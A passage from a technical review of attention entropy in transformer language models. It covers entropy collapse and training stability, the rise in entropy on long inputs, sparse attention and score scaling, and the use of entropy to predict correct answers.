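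Chen and colleagues tested a practical consequence of their interpretation using a training method that gradually adds repeated passes through selected heads, starting from either the deep or the shallow layers. The average score on four benchmarks was 43.49 with the deep layers first, 42.75 with the shallow layers first and 42.10 without repetition. Each score comes from a single run, and the advantage of starting with the deep layers doesn't establish when heads acquired their roles.

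Further training does not necessarily make all attention focused. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* tracked attention entropy while models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Tokens kept a wide range of entropies throughout.

### Does ability change when entropy does?

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) gives the clearest example of a head's attention and a model's ability changing together. Rivière and Trott studied how the Pythia language models learn to interpret ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". At each checkpoint, they measured how well the distance between the model's vectors for the noun in two sentences predicted human ratings of how related the two meanings were.

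Performance changed abruptly around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, had almost reached its final level by step 2,000. The increase in attention from the noun to the disambiguating word followed a similar trajectory in two heads in its third layer, one of which ended with an average weight of 0.76 on that word. Disabling the heads that Rivière and Trott identified impaired performance, so these heads contribute to it.

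The study measured attention weight rather than entropy, but a weight of 0.76 on one token limits the entropy. If a query can read five tokens, its entropy is at most 0.88 nats, compared with 1.61 nats if it attends to all five equally. This head must have become more focused on these nouns as the model improved. The fall in entropy alone wouldn't show that the head had found the right word.

A previous-token head can attend to the disambiguating word just because of its position, since the word comes immediately before the noun in the original sentences. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted phrases such as "kind of" between the two words and tried other changes to the sentences. The heads in the smallest model were poor at attending to the disambiguating word after these changes, while several in a model with 410 million parameters kept attending to it.

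Kim and colleagues found that later OLMo checkpoints were worse at learning new facts and forgot more of what they already knew. They connected this decline to knowledge entropy, which measures how evenly a model uses the units in its feed-forward networks. When they made inactive units more active, the model learned more and forgot less. They didn't run a similar test for attention entropy. Since both entropies fall during training, attention entropy would correlate with the decline in learning even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

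### Training on longer texts

Training on longer texts produces more focused attention. Muhtar and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, using the same total computation for each length. Longer training sequences led to lower average attention entropy at every evaluation length tested.

This comparison holds the evaluation text constant, so it doesn't measure what happens when one trained model reads a longer input. The number of training steps probably doesn't explain the result. To keep computation equal, the model trained on 8,192-token sequences took only 1/32 as many steps as the one trained on 256-token sequences. Since entropy usually falls during training, fewer steps should have left its entropy higher.

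Lower entropy didn't always accompany better predictions. Perplexity improved from 18.51 for the model trained on 256 tokens to 14.51 for 2,048, and was almost the same at 14.52 for 4,096. The model trained on 8,192 tokens had the lowest entropy, but its perplexity of 16.30 was the second worst of the six.

Muhtar and colleagues suggest that softmax produces more peaked weights over longer sequences. But if the scores keep the same spread, softmax alone raises entropy, because ln n − σ²/2 increases with n. The model must therefore have learned something else that focuses its attention. Sinks are a likely candidate, because Barbero and colleagues found that models trained on longer contexts develop more of them. A stronger sink would lower entropy on both short and long evaluation texts. Recalculating the entropies without the first token would show how much of the effect remains.

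### Entropy collapse

In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) coined the term "entropy collapse" for attention entropy falling to near zero during unstable training. They tracked entropy, averaged over queries, heads and examples, in models for images, speech, translation and text. In an image classifier, sharp dips in entropy coincided with swings in the loss. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to almost zero throughout the model and the loss grew out of control.

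They also proved a lower bound on entropy. Treat a query's n scores as a vector of length at most r. The lowest possible entropy then occurs when one score is high and the rest are equal. If the gap between them is Δ = r√(n/(n − 1)), the bound is

H ≥ ln(1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)) + (n − 1)Δe^(−Δ) / [1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)]

The table at the start of the section uses this arrangement, so its entropies are also the bound for 128 tokens. For large gaps, the minimum falls almost exponentially.

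The length of a head's score vector can't exceed the spectral norm of the combined query and key matrices multiplied by a similar norm for the input. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. When the weights grow, the limit on the score vector's length rises, so the lowest entropy that the head can reach falls.

The bound only limits how low entropy can go, and in practice it is very loose. For the initial weights in the earlier example, with heads of size 128 and normalised input vectors, r can be at least 40 for a text of 128 tokens. The minimum entropy allowed by the bound is then less than a trillionth of a nat, although the actual entropy is near its maximum. The bound explains why controlling the weights might help, but it can't be used to predict when entropy will collapse.

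Zhai and colleagues' remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = γW / σ(W)

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The model can still represent the same functions, but the norm can grow only through γ, which makes its growth smoother. Entropy still falls during training with this method, without the sudden drops.

σReparam made training much more reliable in several experiments. For one image classifier, seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up (starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually) diverged under the usual setup. With σReparam, all eight converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4%.

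σReparam gave more mixed results in translation models. With 50 layers each in the encoder and decoder, all three runs of the standard design failed without σReparam and none failed with it. With 100 layers each, all three failed with or without it. In DeepNorm, a design for very deep networks, σReparam reduced failures at 100 layers from two of three runs to none. But the DeepNorm runs with σReparam averaged 28.0 BLEU, while the one run that succeeded without it scored 29.2.

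These results are good evidence that controlling the size of weight matrices helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by preventing low entropy, because the main experiments apply σReparam to every linear layer, including those outside attention.

### How large training runs limit attention scores

Recent large models mostly control the queries and keys directly. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) describes query-key normalisation as widely adopted. In the version that *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) uses, the model divides each query and key by the root mean square of its entries before computing scores. Every query and key then has length √d, so each score lies between −√d and √d, or about ±11.3 when d is 128.

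Many models then multiply the normalised queries and keys by learned gains, which can let the scores grow again. This happened during the development of *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a model that makes predictions from tables. The gains kept growing while the loss stayed nearly constant, and the gradients grew only later. The developers removed the gains from the released model. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), which trains language models with 400 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, the largest score grew slowly and then levelled off.

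The other common method, QK-Clip, leaves the attention formula alone and shrinks the weights when necessary. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) gives the rule. After each training step, the procedure takes the head's largest recent score S and a chosen threshold τ, and calculates

γ = min(1, τ/S)

It then multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √γ. If S is 400 and τ is 100, this halves both sets of weights and so reduces all the head's scores to a quarter of their size. According to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the developers of the language model Kimi K2 used an optimiser with such clipping and reported no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion training tokens.

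Direct comparisons exist for smaller models. In *DriveZero* (2026), a driving model had loss spikes without QK-Clip but none with it at a threshold of 1,000. *QK-Normed MLA* finds that normalisation keeps the largest scores lower than clipping does and produces fewer large spikes.

Neither method ensures that attention stays broad. In the 128-token example, a gap of 10 reduces entropy to 0.06 nats. Normalisation without gains allows gaps of up to 22.6 when d is 128, and a clipping threshold of 100 allows far larger ones. If these methods make training stable, they must do it without preventing individual heads from having almost no entropy.

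Normalisation also has a drawback, because it removes differences in query length, which control how sharply each query attends. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* tests a replacement that encodes this length in a bounded form. In models with 190 million to 7 billion parameters, this gave a lower loss than ordinary attention or query-key normalisation, and the models attended less to the first token.

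### Is collapse a cause or a symptom?

Low entropy and large attention scores both occur in models that work normally. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with scores above 100 in 26 to 28 heads. These heads attend to sinks, and their scores barely changed during further training. A clipping threshold of 100 would have altered these heads for no benefit.

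In *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, Qi, He and colleagues (2025) found near-zero attention entropy in both successful and failed training runs. In what they call benign collapse, each token attends almost entirely to itself. In malignant collapse, the attention weights are equally concentrated, but many queries attend to the same few tokens, which gives the attention matrix a low rank. The model then usually crashes. Entropy can't distinguish these cases, since it is zero whether 128 queries each attend to a different token or all attend to the same one.

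The rank of the attention matrix doesn't fully distinguish healthy models from failing ones. Trained Llama models commonly have heads in which every query attends to the first token, and the attention weights of these heads are also concentrated and low-rank. Zhai and colleagues describe entropy collapse as a failure in which the attention matrix keeps a high rank, whereas Qi and colleagues report a low rank when training crashes. The two groups may be using the same name for different failures.

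Qi and colleagues trace crashes to the combined query and key matrix, whose strength becomes concentrated in a few directions. In a failed image model, the matrix's largest singular value rose gradually, then jumped to about 200,000 as the loss diverged. Qi and colleagues trained several models without warm-up by reducing the learning rate whenever an update was too large relative to the weights. This suggests that overly large updates come first and low entropy follows, but the order remains uncertain because the singular value jumped at the same time as the loss diverged.

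The best evidence that entropy collapse can cause unstable training comes from an experiment by Zhai and colleagues, who multiplied all the attention scores in an image classifier by ten. When they did this at epoch 10, during warm-up, entropy in the first layer fell to nearly zero and training became unstable. When they did so at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though its accuracy remained lower than without the change.

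The difference matched a difference in sharpness, a measure of curvature that describes how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move. If sharpness is too high for the learning rate, each update overshoots. Of the two changes, only the early one pushed sharpness past the estimated limit.

The experiment shows that a sudden increase in scores can destabilise training, but the increase changes more than entropy. Multiplying the scores by ten also multiplies the gradient that passes back through them to the queries and keys by the same factor. Zhai and colleagues consider it unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability.

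Some training failures clearly begin with something other than a change in entropy. Huang and colleagues deliberately introduced rounding errors into the gradient calculation of FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention that most large models use. In one run, the updates to the query and key weights became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the gradient size still looked healthy. Any later change in entropy would be an effect of the rounding errors.

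The evidence best supports treating low entropy as a warning sign that attention scores are growing fast, which can have several causes. A better test of whether low entropy itself makes training fail would multiply the scores by ten when the model computes its output but leave out that factor when it computes gradients. If training still failed, low entropy would be a more plausible cause, and if it didn't, the enlarged gradients would more likely explain the original result.

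## Entropy on longer inputs

Attention entropy usually rises when a trained model processes a longer text, because softmax divides the same total weight among more tokens. If a head's scores stay within fixed limits, its attention must spread almost evenly as the text grows. A head whose top score is far above the rest can stay focused over hundreds of thousands of tokens. In a small 2026 model with ordinary attention, retrieval from long texts failed as entropy rose, and sharpening the attention restored much of the model's retrieval ability. A similar model with sparse attention also failed at retrieval, even though its entropy barely changed.

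### Why attention spreads out

Suppose all of a query's scores lie between −c and c. The numerator of any weight is then at most exp(c), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(−c), so

pᵢ ≤ exp(c) / [n exp(−c)] = exp(2c) / n

Entropy is the average of −ln pᵢ, weighted by pᵢ, and each −ln pᵢ is at least ln n − 2c. Therefore

H ≥ ln n − 2c

Dividing the entropy by ln n gives a normalised entropy of at least 1 − 2c/ln n, which tends to 1 as the text grows. The head must spread its attention over at least n exp(−2c) effective tokens, a fixed share of the text.

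That share can be tiny. With c = 10 and 8,192 tokens, the bound is ln n − 2c = 9.0 − 20 = −11 nats, which gives no information because entropy is never negative. The bound becomes positive only above 485 million tokens. For heads of size 128 with query-key normalisation and no learned gains, whose scores stay within ±11.3, it becomes positive at nearly 7 billion tokens. So although attention must eventually spread out, the bound doesn't prove that it does so at the lengths people use.

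At those lengths, what matters is the gap between the top score and the others. If the other n − 1 tokens all have the same score, one token gets a weight of w when the gap is

ln(n − 1) + ln[w / (1 − w)]

For a weight of 0.9, the second term is 2.2. Doubling the text length raises the required gap by 0.69. The table shows the required gap at several lengths, and what happens to a head whose gap stays at 11.2, the value required for 8,192 tokens.

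| Readable tokens | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 | Weight if the gap stays at 11.2 | Entropy if the gap stays at 11.2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 11.2 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 16,384 | 11.9 | 0.82 | 2.24 |
| 32,768 | 12.6 | 0.69 | 3.82 |
| 65,536 | 13.3 | 0.53 | 5.91 |
| 262,144 | 14.7 | 0.22 | 10.26 |

This head gives the same scores at every length, but its entropy rises almost fivefold between 8,192 and 65,536 tokens. A head with a gap of 20 would still put more than 99.9% of its weight on one token at 262,144 tokens.

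### From simple tasks to whole transformers

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed the practical effect on an easy task. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s starts with a 1, which requires attention to only one position. Models trained on strings of 10 symbols did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000. Models trained on shorter strings put less weight on the first position of the long test strings.

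*LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stated that if attention scores are bounded, entropy grows without limit as the text gets longer. In the paper's plots, the entropy of Llama-2 kept rising past 4,000 tokens, the model's training length. The paper named two other causes of failure on long texts: token distances that the model never saw in training, and the loss of the first tokens when a model keeps only recent text.

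Llama-2's perplexity on scientific papers jumped from 3.8 at 4,000 tokens to about 8,500 at 8,000. Spreading attention probably isn't the main reason for such a sudden failure, since doubling the text requires a gap only 0.69 larger. Han and colleagues reduced perplexity at 8,000 tokens to 3.3 without any training. They let each token attend only to the first few tokens and the most recent 4,000, and capped the distances between tokens at the longest used in training. These changes address all three causes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

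*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to whole transformers. A model with a finite vocabulary starts from a finite set of token vectors. Its feed-forward networks are continuous and its attention heads only average, so the vectors in every layer stay bounded however long the text is. The scores are therefore bounded too, and every head that can read the whole text must spread its attention once the text is long enough.

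They also measured the difference between each head's highest and lowest score on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, with maximums of 14.78 and 32.74. This difference takes the place of 2c in the bound. In a text of this length, a head with a difference of 5.69 can't put more than 7.4% of its weight on any token, and its entropy is at least 2.6 nats. For the head with the largest difference in Gemma 2B, the bound gives no information until the text reaches 2.6 million tokens. The bound therefore restricts typical heads at this length but hardly affects the ones that could pick out a single token. To put half its weight on one token of this file, a head needs a difference of at least 8.3.

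In a more direct test, Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items, then gave it larger sets. Accuracy was 98.6% for 16 items, 81.3% for 256, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384. They then sharpened the attention whenever its entropy was high, which raised accuracy to 57.7% for 1,024 items but only to 14.0% for 16,384. Sharpening mostly helps when the right item already has the highest score, and a larger set has more items that could wrongly score highest.

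### Measuring entropy drift with matched queries

If researchers compare entropy on short texts with entropy on different, longer texts, the words and queries change along with the length. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*. They trained models with 345 million parameters on inputs of 8,192 tokens (8K) and measured entropy at 8K, 16K, 32K and 64K. At every length, they used the last tokens of the same 100 passages and took the final 16 as queries, so a longer input only added earlier text.

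The entropy drift is the absolute change in entropy from the 8K input, calculated for each query in each head and then averaged over all queries, heads and layers. Because it uses absolute changes, a rise in one head can't cancel a fall in another.

In the model with full attention, mean entropy rose from 4.44 nats at 8K to 7.07 at 64K, or from about 85 effective tokens to about 1,180. Normalised entropy also rose, from 0.49 to 0.64. The drift was 2.635 nats, almost equal to the difference between the two means, so decreases in entropy must have been rare or very small.

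When the text became 8 times as long, entropy rose by 2.63 nats, so the effective number of tokens became about 14 times as large. If the longer text had repeated every token eight times with the same score, each weight would have split into eight equal parts, and entropy would have risen by only ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

One likely explanation is that added text brings more competing tokens but no more copies of the tokens a head focuses on. In the example with a fixed gap of 11.2, where every added token competes, entropy rises by 4.68 nats from 8K to 64K. Attention sinks would have the same effect, since a text has only one first token at any length. The scores may also become less spread out. The final tokens are the same at each length, but their query vectors above the first layer depend on the text before them and can change as it grows. Comparing the scores on the shared 8K tokens at each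 length would help separate the two explanations.

Hu and colleagues also measured three sparse designs, in which a query attends to only some blocks of the text:

- Native Sparse Attention (NSA) scores the blocks using compressed summaries and selects a fixed number of them. It combines the selected tokens with the summaries and with nearby text.
- HiLS also selects a fixed number of blocks, each represented by a special landmark token, and adds a window of the latest 512 tokens.
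- *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) selects as many blocks as the scores warrant, so the number can grow with the text.

All four models in the table encode position with a method called HoPE. The first row shows how much entropy would rise if every token were copied.

| Entropy drift from 8K, in nats | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token copied | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.079 |
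| Full attention | 0.709 | 1.664 | 2.635 |
| *DashAttention* | 0.510 | 1.026 | 1.381 |
| NSA | 0.126 | 0.223 | 0.313 |
| HiLS | 0.099 | 0.154 | 0.201 |

At 16K, the drift for full attention is close to the effect of copying every token, and it exceeds that effect only at 32K and beyond.

The drift in *DashAttention* does not contradict its developers' description of it as "non-dispersive", because the term does not mean that entropy stays constant. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) defines complete dispersion as a normalised entropy that tends to 1 for any bounded scores as the input grows. A head can avoid this and still have rising entropy. For example, if the number of tokens with non-zero weight grows in proportion to the square root of the input length, entropy can rise by up to half of ln 8 when the text becomes eight times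 as long. The measured drift of 1.381 nats is about two thirds of ln 8.

### Does the rise in entropy cause failure?

Hu and colleagues tested the full-attention model on three tasks. The first asks for one hidden item in a long text, the multi-key task requires two hidden passages, and variable tracking requires following a chain of three statements. To find out whether broad attention was responsible for the failures, they sharpened it without retraining the model. They multiplied the query at position p, counted from 1, by

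α = 1 + 0.1 ln(p / 8,192)

for every position beyond 8,192. The factor is modest, at 1.14 for 32K and 1.21 for 64K, but it multiplies every difference between scores.

In the example with equal rivals, a head's gap must grow by ln r to keep the same weight on its top token when the text becomes r times as long. Scaling adds 0.1 ln r times the original gap. The two amounts are equal when the original gap is 10, so heads with a larger gap become more focused than before, while heads with a smaller gap still spread out.

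Scaling roughly halved the drift at all three lengths, to 0.360, 0.850 and 1.310 nats. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after scaling. At 8K, where scaling has no effect, the model scored 100% on the single-item task, 99% on the multi-key task and 54% on variable tracking.

| Length | Single item | Multi-key | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 99 → 100 | 92 → 98 | 17 → 19 |
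| 32K | 75 → 100 | 4 → 97 | 5 → 18 |
| 64K | 1 → 100 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 21 |
| 128K | 0 → 98 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 6 |

This is strong evidence that diluted attention caused much of the failure on the first two tasks. A small change to the queries, with no new training, raised multi-key accuracy at 32K from 4% to 97%. Multi-key accuracy in this model also tracks drift quite closely, with or without scaling. It was 92% or more where drift was at most 0.85 nats, 83% at 1.31, 4% at 1.66 and 0% at 2.64.

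Other ways of lowering entropy might not have worked. Scaling moves weight towards the tokens that already have the highest scores, so it helps retrieval only if the relevant tokens are among them.

On variable tracking, scaling reduced the drift to 0.360 nats at 16K, but accuracy was only 19%, compared with 54% at 8K, so the lower accuracy needs another explanation. The task requires several linked pieces of information, so one error can make the whole answer wrong, and sharper attention can't correct a step that selects the wrong statement.

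Entropy may also rise because a model encounters unfamiliar positions. In a version of HiLS that encodes position by rotating queries and keys, as Llama does, entropy had already drifted by 2.367 nats at 16K, and accuracy on all three tasks was zero. Beyond 8K, some of the slower rotations reach angles that never occurred in training. YaRN, a method that slows these rotations and also sharpens attention, restored single-item accuracy to 100% and multi-key accuracy to 65%, the same as at 8K. HiLS limits the number of tokens a query can read, so having more tokens competing for attention can't be the only cause of the drift. The unfamiliar positions probably disrupted the attention scores, which changed both the entropy and the accuracy.

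### Stable entropy and failed retrieval

NSA is the clearest example of a model that fails while its entropy stays almost constant. Its entropy had drifted by only 0.313 nats at 64K, but its single-item accuracy fell from 89% at 8K to 61% at 16K, 25% at 32K and 9% at 128K. HiLS had a similar drift of 0.201 nats and still scored 99% at 512K.

The difference lies in which blocks the two designs select. Hu and colleagues checked how highly each design ranked the blocks containing the required passages. They counted a passage as ranked first if its block came first in at least one layer and group of heads, and used the same rule for the top eight. The table shows the percentages for the single-item task.

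| Design and measure | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, ranked first | 29 | 26 | 6 | 10 |
| NSA, in the top eight | 84 | 62 | 35 | 34 |
| HiLS, ranked first | 97 | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| HiLS, in the top eight | 97 | 95 | 100 | 98 |

NSA's accuracy follows how often the right block ranks in the top eight more closely than how often it ranks first, which is the figure the paper emphasises. At the first three lengths, accuracy is 89%, 61% and 25%, and the right block is in the top eight 84%, 62% and 35% of the time. This makes sense because NSA reads several blocks, so the right one doesn't have to rank first.

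HiLS selects a fixed number of blocks and reads at most about 2,500 tokens per query, so its entropy can't exceed about 7.8 nats at any input length. Longer inputs give it more blocks to choose from, but wrong choices may not show up in the entropy, because the weights on the selected tokens can be distributed the same way whether the choice is right or wrong.

Ranking designs by drift alone can put them in the wrong order. A version of HiLS with T5's relative position biases drifted by 0.807 nats at 64K, more than twice as much as NSA. But at 128K it found the single item 97% of the time, compared with 9% for NSA.

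Low drift isn't enough in HiLS either, because the model also has to give the right block enough weight. In a version with no position encoding, the required passages for the multi-key task were in the top eight 97.5% of the time at 32K, but they ranked first only 39% of the time, and accuracy was 16%. HiLS weights each block by its retrieval score, so a relevant block can be selected and still have little influence. All of these models are small, and Hu and colleagues trained them partly on retrieval tasks like those in the test, so these patterns may not appear in much larger models.

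### Splitting a text without making it longer

Entropy can also rise when the number of tokens stays the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied parallel context encoding in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*. This method divides a text into pieces and processes each one separately. Tokens in one piece can't attend to another, and position numbering restarts at zero in each piece. Only the final part of the input, such as a question, can attend to all the pieces. With P equal pieces, encoding the text takes roughly 1/P as many query-key comparisons as encoding it whole. The method suits inputs made of separate parts, such as a set of retrieved documents.

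When the input to Llama-3.1-8B was split into pieces and encoded in parallel, without further training, the final tokens had much higher attention entropy than usual, although they could attend to the same number of tokens. Length can't explain this rise, because the maximum entropy, ln n, is unchanged. Attention scores were smaller in absolute value, and key norms were also smaller, especially at the start of each piece. Splitting also gives every piece its own attention sinks, whereas normally only the first tokens of the whole text act as sinks.

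Across different numbers of pieces, the correlation between entropy and perplexity was about 0.95, so higher entropy went with worse predictions. This is limited evidence that entropy itself worsens predictions, because adding pieces also disrupts the model in other ways, and almost anything that increases with the number of pieces would correlate with perplexity.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried two ways of lowering the entropy. The first puts the same short instruction before every piece, so that all the pieces share one set of sink tokens. The instruction's meaning isn't important, since even line breaks worked. The second, selective attention, scores each piece by the sum of its five largest attention weights, keeps the few pieces with the highest scores, sets the weights on the others to zero and rescales the remaining weights.

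The table gives results for inputs of 8K tokens. The last row shows selective attention with 64 pieces, which keeps two pieces for the hidden-text tasks and five for the other two tasks. All figures except perplexity are accuracies in percent.

| Pieces | Perplexity | Learning from examples | Questions on documents | Finding hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary attention) | 5.35 | 66.0 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
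| 4 | 6.16 | 57.2 | 50.8 | 81.6 |
| 16 | 7.97 | 34.0 | 41.8 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 10.46 | 10.8 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| 64, selective attention | – | 36.0 | 48.8 | 24.9 |

Selective attention recovered 46% of the lost accuracy in learning from examples, 58% in answering questions about documents and 25% in finding hidden text. The shared prefix helped more with learning from examples, where the relevant information is spread over more pieces. Combining the two worked well overall, but neither method recovered all of the lost accuracy. In Qwen2-7B, the shared prefix lowered entropy less and helped less.

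These experiments support the idea that unusually broad attention causes some of the drop in performance, but both methods change more than entropy. A shared prefix also makes the keys more like those in training, and selective attention removes irrelevant text. With selective attention, entropy sometimes fell below its level in the ordinary model while accuracy remained lower, so returning entropy to its usual level is not enough to restore performance.

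Part of the remaining loss comes from the value vectors, which the entropy formula leaves out. Zhang and colleagues gave the model the keys from ordinary attention but kept the values from parallel encoding. Outside plain text prediction, even with those keys, the model did not consistently do better than it did with their two methods.

### How much to scale the scores

Chiang and Cholak proposed multiplying all scores by ln n. If the other tokens have equal scores and the top token's score is 1 higher, scaling increases the gap to ln n and gives the top token a weight of n / (2n − 1), just over one half at any length. With the scaling, their transformers learned to recognise strings that start with a 1 with perfect accuracy, whatever the length of the training strings. In English-Vietnamese translation, it raised the score from 11.4 to 12.4 BLEU when they trained on short sentences and tested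 on long ones. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

Later theoretical papers differ on whether ln n is the right factor. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified layer in which each token's similarity is 1 to itself and ρ to every other token. The layer multiplies these similarities by γ ln n, so a token's own term in softmax is n^γ and the other terms add up to about n^(1 + γρ). These are equal when γ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 if ρ is 0.5. If γ is smaller, attention becomes even and the tokens' vectors move together, while if γ is larger, each token attends only to itself and no information moves between tokens.

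If scores are instead independent and normally distributed, the highest score already rises with the number of tokens n, roughly as the square root of 2 ln n. Chen, Lin and colleagues also show that a scaling factor proportional to the square root of ln n is then enough. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) bases a scaling rule on this assumption, with a factor that depends on each token's distance from the query. In its test with normally distributed scores, entropy still grew with distance, but only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of distance.

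Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain both results with one quantity. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose score is within t of the highest, counting the top token itself. The critical factor is the largest value of

ln N(t) / t

over all t above zero. If the scores are multiplied by much less than this, the top two tokens get nearly equal weights, and if they are multiplied by much more, entropy falls to zero. For equal rivals at a gap of 11.2, the critical factor is ln n / 11.2, which is 0.80 at 8,192 tokens and 0.99 at 65,536. An unscaled head has a factor of 1, so at 65,536 tokens it is right at the critical point. This matches its weight of 0.53 in the earlier example. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which the critical factor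 depends on how densely the keys lie close to the query.

The best factor also varies in trained models. Hayase and Karakida scaled the scores of Qwen-7B-Chat by powers of ln n on texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens. Perplexity was lowest at a power between 2 and 2.5, although the model's own rule uses a power of 1. But when they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model with a separate learned factor for each position, the factors grew roughly as ln n to the power of 0.4 or 0.5. The experiments measure different things, because the first changes a finished model and the second lets the model adapt to the factor during training.

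A single factor for the whole model is a compromise. When Vasylenko and colleagues let each head of a 120-million-parameter model learn its own factors, the heads learned very different patterns, and a plain logarithm fit many of them poorly. This is expected if some heads pick out one token while others average over many.

They also replaced softmax with entmax, a family of functions that includes sparsemax and can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. If only s tokens have a non-zero weight, entropy can't exceed ln s, however long the text is. With a learned scaling for each head, a model trained on 64 tokens reached 95.3% accuracy on inputs of 65,000 tokens in a synthetic task of recalling paired items. However, a head can't use a relevant token if it gives that token zero weight.

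Developers of recent large models have mostly kept softmax and scaled the scores. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in 2025, includes layers without position encoding and scales the attention scores at inference. The models in *Ministral 3*, which can read up to 256,000 tokens, use YaRN and position-dependent scaling. The same problem affects models that make predictions from tables, and *TabICLv2* (2026) calls it "attention fading".

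*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) tests whether the factor has to grow with length. Its model, HypeNet, combines softmax attention with recurrent layers. With unscaled scores, HypeNet did poorly at finding a hidden sentence in longer texts. Multiplying all scores by a constant 1.5 helped considerably, and a factor that grew with the logarithm of the position worked best. Some of the benefit of scaling therefore comes from sharper attention at every position, and the rest from adjusting the sharpness to text length.

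## Entropy on a single input as a sign of difficulty or error

Researchers also use attention entropy to study how a model handles a single question or word. Higher entropy often goes with wrong answers, harder questions and slower human reading. But the link is weak in some models, and text length may explain part of it.

In these studies, researchers run a model on many inputs and record the attention entropy of its heads or layers on each one, along with an outcome such as whether the answer was correct. They then correlate entropy with the outcome or use it to train a simple classifier. This can show that entropy helps predict the outcome, but not that broad attention caused it.

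### Predicting correct answers

Ostmeier and colleagues tested how well head entropy, their 0-to-1 measure based on Rényi entropy, separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. They averaged it over tokens and then over all heads to get one number per answer, which requires no training. They also trained a logistic regression with a separate coefficient for each head.

They used five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five datasets, covering trivia, questions that combine several facts, medical exams, fact checking and mathematics. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The untrained average scored 0.736, ranging from 0.632 on fact checking to 0.879 on mathematics. An existing attention statistic scored 0.685, the confidence the model stated in words scored 0.655, and the uncertainty of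 its next-token predictions scored 0.646.

The results varied widely between models. The second column of the table gives the average length of the reasoning each model wrote before answering a trivia question.

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Head entropy | Attention statistic | Next-token uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 310 | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 283 | 0.821 | 0.743 | 0.628 |
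| Qwen3-32B | 197 | 0.800 | 0.691 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 154 | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.536 | 0.501 | 0.723 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the untrained average is barely better than chance, but the trained classifier reached 0.879 on trivia, so the model's heads carry information about correctness. Averaging would lose that information if entropy rises with errors in some heads and falls in others.

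The classifier averaged 0.867 across all models when trained and tested on the same dataset, about the same as one trained on the models' hidden vectors (0.868). On a new dataset it did no better than the untrained average, so most of what it had learned was specific to the original dataset. The paper reports the hidden-vector classifier's score on new datasets as 0.739 in the main text but 0.62 in an appendix, so it is unclear whether entropy transfers better than hidden vectors.

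Llama is also the only one of the five that answers without writing out its reasoning first. Ostmeier and colleagues leave its weak result as an open question, but response length could explain it. If models write more reasoning when a question is hard, their later tokens have more text to attend to. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly. If the text doubles and the gap between the scores stays the same, its head entropy rises from 0.19 to 0.33. Response length is not among the study's nine baselines, so we can't tell how much length would predict by itself.

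Ostmeier and colleagues offer a different explanation. Very focused attention barely changes when the scores change slightly, so they take low entropy as a sign that training has settled a head's behavior on that input. High entropy would then suggest that the answer depends on something the model hasn't learned well.

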